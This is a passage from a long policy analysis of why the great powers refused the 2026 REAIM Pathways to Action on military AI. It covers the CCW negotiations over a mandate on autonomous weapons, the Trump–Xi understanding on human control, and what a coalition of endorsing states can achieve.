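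The worry has precedents. The Brussels declaration on landmines and the Oslo declaration on cluster munitions each led to a treaty within sixteen months. REAIM has moved more slowly, but in the same general direction. According to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, the organisers of the Seoul summit took the subject to the General Assembly immediately afterwards. Their first resolution put military AI on the Assembly's agenda and requested a report from the secretary-general. The second arranged the June 2026 meeting, which the article suggested might prepare the way for an open-ended working group, a UN forum that every member state can join. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that the United States did not attend that meeting.

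The Pathways take note of both resolutions. If the United States had endorsed the Pathways, it would have supported a text that cited a resolution it had opposed two months earlier.

But staying out gives a state little protection. Unlike any REAIM text, the Brussels and Oslo declarations promised a treaty from the start, and the resulting bans went ahead without the great powers. An unexplained refusal also does little to stop customary law from forming. A government could protect itself better by endorsing the text and stating in writing that it creates no law. The United States used such a disclaimer in the same statement on regional security, repeating that the Pact for the Future, a non-binding UN text of 2024, "does not create or alter existing international legal obligations".

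Fear of future law fits Russia's conduct better. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report of a November 2026 CCW conference on autonomous weapons. That word could have started work on a binding treaty, and the Pathways contain nothing comparable.

### Loss of freedom while the technology moves

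In 1899, Captain Mahan objected to banning gas shells because nobody yet knew what the weapon could do, and the same objection has returned in the debate on AI. In its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), the United States promised to resist "unnecessary restrictions that could hinder progress". Russia considers it premature to discuss banning or restricting AI weapons until states agree on basic terms, including what "AI" means. Jin argues that China is catching up quickly and wants room to develop its own systems. Pearson, in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, thinks that neither China nor the United States will give up a technological advantage for the sake of caution.

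The Pentagon adopted a new AI strategy four weeks before the A Coruña summit. Just Security reports that it called for replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism" and accepted no limit on AI more specific than "any lawful use". Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the strategy also ordered officials to find and eliminate "bureaucratic barriers" to using AI.

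Some of those barriers could be the precautions that the Pathways recommend. Suppose a company delivers a model that finds missile launchers in satellite images better than the one an army is using. Commanders want it within weeks, and an official ordered to speed things up might see the recommended tests and training mostly as a delay.

That official could still have approved the model, because the Pathways make none of these steps compulsory. The United States also says it already sets the "gold standard" for military AI. If so, it could have endorsed the text without changing its practices, as it did with the 2022 declaration on explosive weapons.

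The argument is stronger when applied to future policy, because a government that may want to relax its own rules has a reason not to endorse them abroad. Xinhua correspondent 谭 (2026) reports in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* that President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. That September, American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards from a UN draft that had no legal force. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) lists among them a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, and 谭 adds that the diplomats cut the words "predictable" and "reliable". Several provisions of the 2023 directive resembled the deleted safeguards. These events show that the United States will resist even non-binding wording close to its own policy, though they came months after A Coruña and cannot establish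 what American officials were thinking in February.

### Distrust of rivals whose compliance nobody can check

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, quoted by Waldersee, said at the summit that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits on military AI but did not want to limit themselves when their adversaries might not. Jin makes the same comparison. It matters whether this is a prisoner's dilemma in the strict game-theory sense, because a declaration cannot help in one but can help in a very similar game.

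Suppose two rival powers must each choose between restraint and racing ahead with military AI. The table gives invented payoffs for one of them, with higher numbers better. The rival faces the same payoffs.

| This state's choice | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint, in both games | 3 | 1 |
| Racing, in the first game | 4 | 2 |
| Racing, in the second game | 2.5 | 2 |

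The first game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival restrains itself, racing earns 4 and restraint earns 3. If the rival races, racing earns 2 and restraint earns 1. Let *p* be the probability that the rival restrains itself. The average payoffs are then:

- restraint: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*
- racing: 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*

Racing earns a state one point more than holding back, whatever the value of *p*. Even if a declaration convinced each state that the other would almost certainly hold back, both would still race. Each would then earn 2, although each would earn 3 if both held back.

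In the second game, a state that races against a restrained rival earns only 2.5, perhaps because its hurried systems cause accidents or its allies stop sharing intelligence with it. The average payoff from racing becomes 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p*. Restraint has the higher average payoff when 1 + 2*p* is greater than 2 + 0.5*p*, which is true when *p* exceeds two thirds. When *p* is 0.5, restraint earns 2 and racing earns 2.25, so a cautious state races. When *p* is 0.8, restraint earns 2.6 and racing earns 2.4. A signal that raised each state's estimate of *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 would therefore move both from racing to restraint.

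An endorsement may not be convincing. Even in the second game, a state that has secretly decided to race earns 2.5 if its rival holds back and only 2 if its rival races too, so it has a reason to endorse the declaration and hope that its rival believes it. An endorsement is more convincing if it comes with something that a racing state would be reluctant to accept, such as a delay in fielding a new system or a visit by foreign officers.

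Repetition can also make restraint the better choice, even in the first game. Suppose each state holds back until the other races, and then races forever. A state that races first gains one point in that round, scoring 4 instead of 3, but loses one point in every later round. It gains nothing overall if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. The wartime restraint on gas between Germany and the Allies worked roughly like this. But a state can retaliate only against a breach it notices, so this solution depends on verification.

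Arms control has a mixed record on verification. Wan and colleagues sorted 128 agreements concluded between 1817 and 2021 by how they check compliance. In the strictest agreements, an independent body confirms what states report. Others rely on states' own reports or only let parties raise concerns with one another, and nearly 40% provide no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

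These figures are a rough guide, because the team produced them at a two-day research event and counted agreements without measuring whether states obeyed them. A subheading also misstates the 40% of agreements as 40% of "all regulated weapons". The team concludes that verification requires mutual trust at a time of shared vulnerability, but a count by decade cannot establish that. Weak verification also does not always lead to cheating. The parties to the cluster munitions ban destroyed their stocks even though the treaty has no independent inspectorate.

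Military AI would be harder to check than shells or missiles. An inspector can count missiles in their silos, but she might not be able to tell from examining a drone whether its software waits for a human order before attacking. Its owner could also install different software after she left.

But distrust does not explain the refusals very well. Ukraine would suffer more than almost any other state from holding back alone, because it is at war with Russia, which has not endorsed any REAIM text. It endorsed the Pathways anyway, as did Brekelmans's own government. They could do so because the text commits them to so little that a rival could hardly exploit their compliance.

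### Which game military AI resembles

The answer depends on what a military uses AI for. Human control over nuclear launches probably belongs to the second game. A state would gain little by letting software order a launch while its rival kept humans in charge, and an error could destroy both countries. The main exception is a state that fears a surprise attack on its leaders, which might see automatic retaliation as insurance. Crisis communication, which the Pathways ask states to consider, fits the second game even better. A hotline helps only if both sides answer it, and using one doesn't require either side to reveal how its weapons work.

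In peacetime, an army has good reason to test its targeting system whatever its rival does, because it wants to know whether the system confuses a school bus with a troop carrier, or its own vehicles with the enemy's. In a war this can change, because a month of testing means fighting for that month without the system.

The first game is a much better fit for autonomous weapons and for AI that recommends targets. A drone that needs a human order becomes useless when the enemy jams its radio link, so an army whose drones can attack without an order has a large advantage. The side that processes targets faster can strike first, and outsiders cannot see whether an analyst studied a recommendation for ten minutes or ten seconds. Klare reports that many participants at the June 2026 UN meeting warned that faster decisions could cause unintended escalation and unnecessary civilian deaths. Escalation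 would also hurt the state that races, which makes the game slightly more like the second. But a government may give little weight to the deaths of another country's civilians.

Governments had to consider all these uses in a single text. A great power could have had good reasons to accept the clauses on testing and crisis communication and still not want to endorse the others. But the clause on target recommendations requires too little to be much of an obstacle.

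### Objection to who writes the rules and where

Russia and the United States object to different forums. Russia wants states to discuss military AI in the UN Disarmament Commission and in the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons. It praises the expert group for balancing humanitarian concerns against "the legitimate defence interests of States". Both forums work by consensus, so Russia can block any result there. The United States rejects efforts to govern AI through the UN or other global bodies.

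China's position is closer to Russia's. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) notes that both governments consider the CCW group the best forum. Between the Hague and Seoul summits, Russian and Chinese officials agreed to coordinate more closely in that group, according to the South China Morning Post's *Russia and China compare notes on ‘military use of artificial intelligence’*. China endorsed the REAIM text in The Hague but refused the one in Seoul, though the Russian statement about the talks does not show that Russia persuaded it to.

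Jin writes that China sees a risk of "Western-dominated technological hegemony" in the existing framework. This complaint has some basis because the Netherlands started REAIM and the United States promoted it heavily under Biden. But Kenya and Singapore were among the co-hosts in Seoul, and Pakistan, a close partner of China, endorsed the Pathways. China itself endorsed the Call to Action in 2023, when REAIM was at least as Western. It had also endorsed the Montreux Document on private military companies, which governments drafted outside the UN.

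Russia seems to object to the rules themselves at least as much as to where other governments write them, since it has not supported stronger rules in the forums it prefers. At the UN meeting in June, which was open to every member state, its representative was "adamantly opposed" to any binding measures, according to Klare. In November it resisted negotiations in the CCW.

Jin also argues that the United States prefers to write rules in a "small circle" of allies. This describes the 2023 Political Declaration fairly well, apart from its wide membership. It does not describe US policy in 2026, when the United States had stopped promoting its own declaration and refused another that most of its main allies supported.

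### Domestic politics and strained alliances

In late 2023 the Pentagon's news service described the United States as "leading global efforts to build strong norms" for military AI (Vergun, *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*). The United States voted for a UN resolution on the subject in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025 (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The main change between the two votes was that Trump had replaced Biden.

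The new administration has refused many international texts that have nothing to do with weapons. A week after the A Coruña summit, it opposed the creation of a UN scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2 (Associated Press, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026). In May it rejected a UN declaration on migration (Shakil and Psaledakis, *US rejects UN migration forum declaration, State Department says*, 2026). In its new National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon dismissed the "rules-based international order" as a "cloud-castle" abstraction. American officials may therefore have refused the Pathways without objecting to any particular clause.

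Their hostility to such texts has limits, though. The United States joined the consensus on a cyber security resolution in the same statement that explained its vote against the military AI resolution, while rejecting several paragraphs of the report behind the cyber resolution. The administration had also sent representatives to a regional REAIM consultation in June 2025. It could have treated the Pathways the same way as the cyber resolution, and nobody outside the government seems to know why it did not.

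Strained alliances probably affected other countries more. Several people at the summit told Waldersee that tensions between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitate to endorse joint texts. Horowitz and Kahn argue that governments unsure of their future relations with Washington find it difficult to endorse principles that the great powers might oppose. RSIS mentions European concern that the United States might annex Greenland.

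This may help explain why Poland and the Baltic states, which depend heavily on American protection, are not among the endorsing states. But Britain, Japan and South Korea also rely on the United States, and they endorsed the text. So did Denmark, to which Greenland belongs. Concern about American displeasure evidently did not stop them, and it cannot explain why the United States itself refused.

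### A text too vague to be worth endorsing

Jin claims that both China and the United States regarded the declaration as incomplete. Its general principles did not deal adequately with autonomous weapons or errors on the battlefield, and no one was obliged to follow them. Horowitz and Kahn, who support REAIM, also say that its texts typically contain common-sense commitments.

If the promises were empty, however, the two governments could have endorsed them for a little good publicity, as they did with a vaguer text in 2023. Yasmin Afina, the UN researcher who advised on the REAIM process, gave Waldersee nearly the opposite explanation. She said some participants, whom she did not name, were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

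Jin's account also describes the declaration as a possible constraint on China's technology. Both claims can be true if the text is too weak to restrain a rival but specific enough for critics to quote. An American president would face such criticism in Congress and the press. The Chinese government has less to fear from its own legislature and press, so the argument applies better to the United States than to China.

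Russia's complaint about vagueness is more persuasive. If a government promises to use AI "responsibly", its enemies can accuse it of breaking that promise whenever a strike goes wrong. Clearer definitions would reduce the problem, but Russia also objects to discussing "reliability, explainability and traceability", which it calls subjective. At least reliability is measurable, because engineers can count how often a system fails under given conditions.

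### Which explanations fit both 2023 and 2026

When the United States and China endorsed the Call to Action in February 2023, they were already military rivals and neither could inspect the other's software. REAIM was already outside the UN, and the Call to Action was vaguer than the later texts. None of these conditions can explain by itself why both governments had changed their minds by 2026, but a condition that grew stronger over that period could. For example, both governments may now place more value on their freedom to develop military AI, because armies have found many more uses for it since 2023. No public record shows how much weight either government gave to this.

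The change of administration best fits the timing of the American refusal. Biden's government endorsed the Blueprint in September 2024, even though it was more specific than the Call to Action. The Pathways were even more demanding in some respects, but that is unlikely to be the main reason the United States refused, because the Trump administration had also opposed the much more modest UN resolution of 2025. Fear of future law is also unlikely to be the main reason, because REAIM's sponsors had already taken military AI to the General Assembly in 2024, and the United States voted for their resolution.

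China's change of position needs a different explanation, because China refused the Blueprint before Trump returned to office. Just Security attributes that refusal mainly to the clause on human control of nuclear weapons. China has not confirmed this, and it also refused the 2026 text, which did not contain the clause. Both refusals could reflect a dislike of more specific commitments, or a preference for Xi's own initiative, which did not exist when China endorsed the Call to Action. But China endorsed the French statement on AI in general in 2025, so any preference for Xi's initiative must have been stronger on military matters.

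Human control itself seems a less likely obstacle for China. In March 2026, a month after A Coruña, Chinese defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). His statement goes further than the Pathways. But Jiang was answering a question about the Pentagon's demands on American technology companies, and a remark aimed at a rival commits China to less than a list of procedures for its own army would.

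Russia's position did not change, so a constant cause is enough to explain it, such as Russia's preference for forums where it has a veto.

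## March to December 2026: what the great powers accepted instead

None of the three great powers endorsed the Pathways to Action in February 2026, but they kept discussing military AI elsewhere. By late November they had accepted two more years of CCW talks on autonomous weapons, with no promise that these would produce binding rules. The United States had also announced an understanding with China that humans should stay involved in major military actions.

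### The June meeting and the October vote

The United States did not attend the UN meeting on military AI in Geneva in June, and Russia opposed any binding measures there. China sounded more favourable. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in Geneva that month that military AI could raise the risk of miscalculation and escalation, and that weapons should remain under human control. That account comes from *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. According to the report, China also does not want AI safety to become a pretext for technological barriers.

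Speaking in Beijing soon afterwards, Robin Geiss, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, conceded that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic in the current climate. But he thought countries broadly agreed that the laws of war apply to AI weapons, that humans must control the use of force, and that AI should stay out of nuclear command (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). Governments can agree on such principles fairly easily while each decides for itself what counts as control.

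On 29 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a resolution calling on the CCW's parties to begin negotiations on autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. The United States, Russia and China had each cast the same vote on the Assembly's resolution in December 2025.

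Not all 163 supporters wanted a treaty soon. At the CCW three weeks later, about 100 countries backed binding rules on a short timetable, according to another Reuters report, *'Killer robots'* (The News International, 2026). Four of the five states that voted against the resolution are parties to the CCW, and any one of them could block the negotiations that the majority had just requested there.

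### What each side proposed for the CCW

The CCW's expert group had spent three years working under a limited mandate (UNODA, 2025). Its members had to "consider and formulate" elements for a possible instrument, all of them had to agree, and the mandate left open what kind of instrument it would be. The group finished on 4 September 2026, after American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards from the draft.

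日本時事新聞 reports that the remaining text still says armed forces should use autonomous weapons under responsible human command, limit the targets, duration and area of an attack, and be able to deactivate the weapons where feasible. They should also guard against operators trusting the machine too much. An army that sends a drone to attack any armoured vehicle it finds would have to set a suitable search area and time limit, but the text contains no maximum for either. The Red Cross pointed out that the group had agreed on no prohibitions and had only confirmed general principles of existing law. A ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict had wide support, but the group left it out.

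Governments then proposed different mandates for the next stage.

| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Ambassador Schialer of Peru | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Mandate adopted in November | Instrument of undecided legal form | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

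Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the fastest proposal, which left the specific prohibitions to the negotiators (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). On 22 October a wider coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, also called for a mandate to negotiate. Britain did not join them, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian.

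Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the conference committee on the subject, offered a compromise on 23 October that gave the negotiators an extra year. Løvold (2026) describes his draft in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

In its paper of 4 November, the United States argued that a non-binding instrument would be best because governments could revise it as technology and military practice changed, and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also wrote that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians when armies use them properly. It wanted a five-year mandate, with a report to the next review conference in 2031.

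A non-binding text is easier to revise but also easier to abandon, as the Pentagon did with its promise on cluster munitions. The proposed timetable also weakens the argument about speed. States could not have applied the instrument before 2029, whereas the Oslo process produced a treaty on cluster munitions in about fifteen months.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW review conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reported that diplomats had expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and its objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, but they continued to discuss the mandate in closed sessions.

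Løvold followed the changes to Schialer's proposal over the last two days.

- By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main provisions in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
- On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what that meant.
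- During the night, supporters of a treaty stopped insisting on a protocol. They accepted an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one with "binding and non-binding elements".
- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft asked states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate".
- By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

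Løvold's account appears in a newsletter of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, confirmed its main point. He said that some countries, which he did not name, had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The head of the Russian delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind.

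Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russians were deliberately wasting time, while the Americans were looking for a text that everyone could accept (Bot Mutiny, *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva*, 2026). The United States still refused to commit to a binding protocol. It could be more cooperative because Russia was already blocking the wording both governments disliked.

China's position is harder to establish. Drawing on the Guardian's report, Bot Mutiny lists China among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol, but does not specify what kind of protocol China had in mind. The response was more favorable than China's abstention in October, but it committed China to little, because Russia was likely to block a protocol anyway and China could have vetoed any result it disliked if talks had begun.

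### What the new mandate requires

The final document, as 日本時事新聞 summarises it, requires the expert group to write an instrument that sets out how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should put them into practice. The group must also consider whether those laws need codifying or developing. In 2028 it is to report to the parties and recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether they should adopt it as a binding protocol.

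The group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. Its chair will report on progress when the parties meet on 10–12 November that year. Russia and the United States can still veto a recommendation for a protocol.

The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one because the group must now write the instrument, rather than a list of elements for one. The United States got its ten days a year and avoided a commitment to binding rules, but it did not get its five-year timetable. Supporters of a treaty got a deadline in 2028. One of their diplomats told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

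### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

While delegates in Geneva were arguing over the mandate, Trump and Xi met on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described their understanding on military AI to the television channel CNBC the next day. He used "SI", for "super intelligence", which is the administration's preferred term for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of what the two presidents had agreed:

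- humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These versions promise different things. If a general approved an offensive and then let five hundred drones choose their own targets for a week, that would break the first version, since no human would take part in the drones' decisions. It would satisfy the third, because a human launched the operation. Whether it satisfied the second would depend on whether the "action" is the offensive or each drone's attack.

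Bessent did not define "major" or "involved". An officer who spends four seconds approving a target is involved in some sense. It is also unclear whether "SI" covers the targeting software that armies use today or only much more capable systems.

Bessent is the only official source for these words, and China does not appear to have confirmed them, though it has said similar things before. After Xi visited the White House in September, the Chinese government's summary said that "AI must be kept under human control" (Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). So China may well accept the general idea, but there is no Chinese text to check Bessent's wording against. A week after his interview, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

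The September meeting had more practical results. According to the American account, the two countries agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Lonergan points out that neither measure includes verification or enforcement.

### One nuclear promise accepted and two refused

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Yet no nuclear-armed state voted for the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. The United States and China evidently still accepted the idea of human control, but their agreement covered only the final decision to use the weapons. The resolution dealt with a wider set of risks, and governments without nuclear weapons had promoted it.

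The breadth of the resolution matters because both countries show signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear-related systems. SIPRI researcher Lora Saalman, cited by AsiaOne, noted these signs in February 2026 but still regarded the 2024 Biden–Xi statement as an important point of agreement. An AI system that analyses missile warnings for the president, for example, is compatible with that statement as long as the president decides whether to launch, but it would attract much more scrutiny under a text about AI and nuclear weapons in general.

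China's refusal of the REAIM Blueprint is a closer comparison. China declined to endorse it in September 2024, reportedly because of its clause on human control of nuclear weapons, but two months later Xi agreed to the statement with Biden. The United States had accepted both texts, so a lack of reciprocity cannot explain the difference. The Blueprint's clause was broader and used Western wording, whereas China negotiated the later sentence itself, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. If the nuclear clause was the obstacle, China's role in the wording and the narrower scope probably both mattered.

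The change of American president does not fully explain the 2025 vote either. Britain had endorsed the Blueprint, including its nuclear clause, but did not vote for the resolution.

### Five conditions for adherence

These cases and the older ones suggest five conditions that make a great power more likely to accept a rule. The conditions are a checklist rather than a theory, because they come from the same cases used to test them.

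Narrow rules are usually easier to accept, but states have also rejected narrow rules and endorsed broad ones. The United States, China and Russia have all joined the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which bans one kind of weapon and had 111 parties by May 2026. The United States voted against the 1899 ban on gas shells, although that ban was just as narrow. Both the United States and China endorsed the REAIM Call to Action, which was broad and vague.

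Major powers also accept measures more readily when their main rival reciprocates. When Washington and Moscow agreed to exchange launch notices, each received the same kind of information it gave. However, the United States endorsed the 2022 declaration on explosive weapons although neither Russia nor China did, and China refused the Blueprint even though the United States, its main rival, had endorsed it.

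Great powers also prefer texts they helped write. China helped draft the Montreux Document on private military companies and endorsed it. Yang quotes a retired Chinese colonel, Zhou Bo, who wants China and the United States to lead in writing rules for military AI instead of waiting for Europe. But China also took part in discussions on the Hague missile code and then refused it. The United States eventually endorsed guidelines on schools that campaigners had drafted and American diplomats had opposed. In November Russia could contest every line of the CCW mandate, and it accepted the text only after the obligations were removed.

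A rule's small effect on military operations explains more of the cases, including the American endorsement of the Montreux Document and Britain's late acceptance of the ban on expanding bullets. But a state may still refuse such a rule. The United States rejected the ban on expanding bullets although it had no plans to use them, and it also refused the undemanding Pathways to Action.

Verification matters most when a rule requires states to give up something important. Under New START, the United States and Russia accepted limits on nuclear weapons that they relied on, and each could inspect the other's forces. Nobody can verify the Biden–Xi statement, but the United States and China accepted it anyway. Cheating on it would bring little advantage, so inspection matters less than it would for a rule on autonomous drones.

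Whether great powers accept a rule therefore seems to depend on both how much they must give up and whether they can verify compliance. They have accepted rules without verification when they had little to give up, and more demanding rules when verification was included. It is hard to find a case among these where they gave up a weapon they relied on without being able to check their rival. Even verification may not be enough for long, since New START has now lapsed.

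### Proposals from American and Chinese experts

In September 2026 Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed safeguards for the United States and China in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, which presents an American and a Chinese perspective. Both take part in a long-running dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University. Neither government has publicly endorsed their ideas.

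They were worried that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network and the other government would have only minutes to decide whether it was under attack. The system might have malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or been hacked. Jiang also described how one country's defensive AI could respond automatically to something suspicious, and the other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate.

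Jiang's proposed military hotline for AI incidents meets most of the five conditions. It is narrow and reciprocal, both governments would design it, and neither would have to give up a weapon to use it. The incident channel announced in September may be a first version. It is less clear whether the hotline would work. AsiaOne cites Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who has questioned the existing US–Chinese crisis line because Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. In her view, nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have decided how to respond, which can take days. A hotline for incidents that unfold in minutes would need officers on both sides with permission to answer it.

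A rule against letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons is also achievable, since it mostly repeats what Biden and Xi said. Other nuclear powers could adopt it, as Breaking Defense (2025) proposed. Britain and France have already made similar statements, so Russia would be the most important addition.

Sisson and Jiang also want to restrict AI cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. Sisson would let only humans initiate such attacks. The rule is narrow, and both countries have good reason to want it. But a government that finds an intruder in its network might not be able to tell whether a human ordered the attack, so it could rarely prove that the rule had been broken. Both countries would also give up more if the rule covered automatic defences, which have to respond faster than a person can. Jiang's wider protection for energy, finance and healthcare would probably be harder to agree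 on, because it would cover many more targets that armed forces might want to attack in a war.

Jiang's call for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" addresses the main weakness of the Shenzhen understanding. Without one, he warned, both countries could use identical language for very different levels of autonomy. But that freedom is partly why such language is easy to accept. American and Chinese experts have tried for years to agree on a glossary of AI terms without finishing one, and the American side's terminology omits "meaningful human control", according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025). A precise definition would make the promise harder to accept, perhaps by ruling out weapons that one of the countries already has.

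Geiss goes furthest, suggesting that the United States and China discuss a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define. A moratorium would require both countries to slow down where each fears losing its lead, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a laboratory had crossed a threshold. Trump has warned that broad restraints could help China, while China sees many American technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance (The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026)). On the evidence of earlier agreements, a moratorium has little chance without much better verification.

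### If they accept it, does it constrain them?

A critic could object that the rules that meet these conditions are mostly ones that do not matter. If great powers accept promises that require little change from them, that suggests they expect to go on as before. The European powers of 1868 gave up a bullet that their infantry hardly needed. The Biden–Xi statement is not known to have stopped either country from doing something it wanted to do, and Bessent himself said that the competition for AI supremacy would not affect the Shenzhen understanding.

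Lonergan accepts part of this, writing that the planned US–Chinese talks and incident channel are not arms control and would neither restrain innovation nor change the balance of AI power. She judges them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to start a war by accident. This is a reasonable defence of a hotline, which can be useful even if neither side gives up anything, but a weaker one of promises about human control, because these are supposed to limit what armies do.

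But a promise that is easy for a government to make can become hard to keep. The United States kept Roosevelt's promise not to use gas first in the Pacific in 1945, when gas might have saved American lives. The Pentagon did not keep its 2008 promise on cluster munitions.

The statement on nuclear decisions could face the same test if faster missiles left a president so little time that automatic retaliation seemed attractive. The Shenzhen understanding could face it much sooner, in any war where jamming cuts drones off from their operators. It has less official backing than Roosevelt's promise or the Pentagon's, both of which the government published in its own words. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, where they could issue a joint text that defines a "major" action and specifies what the human has to do.

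## What a coalition can achieve without the great powers

The 45 governments that have endorsed the Pathways to Action include 24 of NATO's 32 members, as well as Japan, South Korea and Ukraine, according to the list kept by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Some of these countries make components that military AI depends on, and many share software or data with American forces. That gives them some influence over the United States, but it also makes them dependent on it. They have much less to offer China and Russia, or to withhold from them.

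### The five channels applied to software

Reputational pressure worked against landmines because anyone could see the injuries and name the weapon that caused them. A mistake involving targeting software is harder to recognise. On 28 February 2026, when the American and Israeli strikes on Iran began, a Tomahawk missile hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Iran counted 168 deaths, most of them children. According to a Military Times investigation cited by Wan and colleagues, the likely cause was that the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, had processed old data that still classified the school as a military compound. Photographs of the ruins could not show whether the software, the data or a careless officer was at fault. An army that keeps the records recommended in the Pathways could show which was. Without those records, critics of the strike will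 struggle to condemn the way the army used AI.

Interoperability gave American allies some leverage over cluster munitions, but with AI it mostly works against them. A country could ban cluster bombs and still fly beside the Americans, but if it rejects the shared software, its officers may not see the same map. Armies that fight together must share data constantly, and Umi Ariga of the Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA) argues in *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026) that this ties allies to American software updates, testing rules and technical standards. Ariga compares their position to that of European air forces that fly the American F-35, since some operators fear that Washington could ground the jets by withholding updates.

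The coalition appears to have more leverage in the supply chain, but it would be hard to use against military AI alone because chips have many uses. Japan and South Korea process materials and design chips, and the Netherlands dominates the market for advanced chip-making equipment. The Dutch government could not keep its machines from contributing to targeting software without also disrupting supplies to hospitals, banks and its own army. Investors face a similar problem. A pension fund could sell its shares in a maker of cluster munitions at little cost, but to avoid every company whose models an army uses, it would have to stop investing in much of the technology industry.

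In February 2026 the American AI company Anthropic refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk, which banned it from doing business with military contractors, and made a deal with its competitor OpenAI the same day, according to Hiebert. Yet within hours American forces were reportedly relying on Anthropic's model Claude, which ran inside Maven, for operations in Iran. The Pentagon couldn't stop using Claude immediately, but it quickly found another supplier, so a limit set by a single company may last only until the military can switch.

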